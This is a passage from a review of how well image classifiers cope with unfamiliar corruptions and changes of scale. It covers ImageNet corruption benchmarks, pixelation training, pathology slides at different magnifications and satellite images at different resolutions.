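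Mintun and colleagues next built a new corruption set for ImageNet. Of 30 candidate corruptions, they chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C and set their strengths so that the new set was about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows by how many percentage points four training methods reduced error compared with ordinary training.

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the dissimilar corruptions |
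|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise added in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix (several altered copies blended together) | 8.9 | 5.3 |

Every method does worse on the unfamiliar corruptions. Patch Gaussian, the narrowest, keeps only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half. Several robust models that relied little on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new set is not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues attribute the difference to breadth, since a method that applies many kinds of change is more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption. In their tests, a small share of similar examples was enough to improve performance.

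If the same holds for size, a network trained at several resolutions should do better on changes that look like resizing, such as blur or pixelation, and gain little on paintings or odd poses. Mintun and colleagues did not test this, but Taori and colleagues came close when they trained a ResNet-50 on images pixelated to varying degrees. Pixelation is the blocky loss of detail that comes from shrinking an image and enlarging it again.

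Its ordinary accuracy was 68.5%, against 76.1% for the same network with ordinary training. On ImageNetV2 its effective robustness rose from −0.36 to 1.17 points, but its accuracy must have fallen by something like 7 or 8 points, because the loss in ordinary accuracy was far larger than that gain. On images taken from YouTube videos, its accuracy was 2.0 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. Video frames are often blurred and compressed, so this fits the idea that training on one kind of change helps with similar ones.

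The correlations across their robust models are consistent with this. Robustness to pixelation had a correlation of 0.61 with effective robustness on one set of video frames and 0.48 on another, but 0.27 on ImageNetV2, 0.05 on ImageNet-A and 0.03 on ObjectNet. Average robustness over all corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues warn that these correlations need not be causal.

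Some newer evidence suggests that robustness to one kind of change can carry over to quite different kinds, though it concerns rotation rather than scale. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) built quarter-turn symmetry into ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and compared it with the ordinary version on images from other sources. The symmetric network was 15.26 points better when trained on one collection of pets and tested on another collection of dogs. It was 2.25 points better on tissue slides from other hospitals and 1.49 points better on a second collection of scenes.

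None of these shifts consists mainly of rotated pictures. However, the advantage also exists on the original data and grows when training pictures are scarce. The gains might therefore come from the network learning more from few examples, and the comparison does not subtract the gain that accuracy on the original data predicts. Built-in scale channels also help most when data are scarce, so a similar test with them would be worth running.

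### Microscopes and satellites

Images can also differ in scale without being resized. Pathologists examine tissue at several magnifications, and going from 10× to 40× makes every cell appear four times as wide. *Magnification-Aware Distillation (MAD)* (2025) tested how this affects pretrained models by training a linear classifier on their features of tissue tiles at 10× and applying it unchanged at 40×. The intersection over union between predicted and true tissue regions fell from 0.889 to 0.576 for a fine-tuned version of DINOv2. It also fell notably for UNI and Prov-GigaPath, two models built for pathology.

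How much performance a model loses depends on the magnifications it was trained on. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), several pathology models did well at 0.25 to 0.5 microns per pixel and much worse towards 2 microns, where one pixel covers up to 64 times the area. Among the strongest models, UNI-v2 did best on the fine images and Atlas on the coarse ones.

Two studies of tissue images disagree about how to handle changes in magnification. *Histo-MExNet* (2026) favours training on all magnifications together. It describes the visible evidence as changing from the arrangement of ducts and lobules at 40× to the texture of single cells at 400×. *Magnification-Invariant Image Classification via Domain Generalization and Stable Sparse Embedding Signatures* (2026) left one magnification out of training and tested on it. Adding synthetic images gave no stable gain and lowered performance at 400×. Penalizing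 features that reveal the magnification did better than ordinary training throughout.

The findings may not conflict. Joint training covers every magnification in the test set, while the other study measures scale generalisation, which is harder. The same pattern appears in ordinary photographs, where augmentation helps mainly at the sizes it covers.

A fixed model can also be less accurate on more detailed images. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) found that models tended to grade cancers more accurately at 10× magnification than at 40×, although an expert pathologist considered 40× the most convenient for the task.

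In satellite images, the counterpart of magnification is the ground sampling distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) explains that people label sharp images because they can't see the details in coarse ones, but the classifier may later run on free, coarser images from satellites such as Landsat, which creates a mismatch.

*GEO-Bench-2* (2025) trained models on images at their original resolution and blurred only the validation and test images. Scores tended to fall for all models across five datasets. Training on the degraded images prevents most of this loss in at least one task. *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to classify land use in aerial images that software had reconstructed from coarser versions. Accuracy was 98.6% on the sharp images, and the only significant drop was to 97.5%,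 when the images had been reduced fourfold before reconstruction.

Some satellite image tasks need little detail. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reduced the images in MLRSNet, a collection of labelled aerial and satellite scenes, from 224 to 32 pixels and found only a marginal loss in performance, far less than ImageNet classifiers lose at 32 pixels. A forest or a harbour may be recognisable from its layout alone, and training on MLRSNet already exposes a model to a hundredfold range of scales, from 10 centimetres to 10 metres per pixel.

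Blurring a sharp image doesn't exactly reproduce what a different sensor would capture. *One Adapter, Every Resolution* (2026) instead grouped 4,430 questions about satellite images by the images' native ground sampling distance and tested four multimodal models on them. GeoLLaVA-8K, designed for very large images, fell from 58.0% on images finer than half a metre per pixel to 46.0% on those coarser than two metres. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, rose from 46.6% to 51.3%. Each group comes from a different collection with its own questions, so differences in difficulty also affect the scores, but they can't explain the opposite trends on their own.
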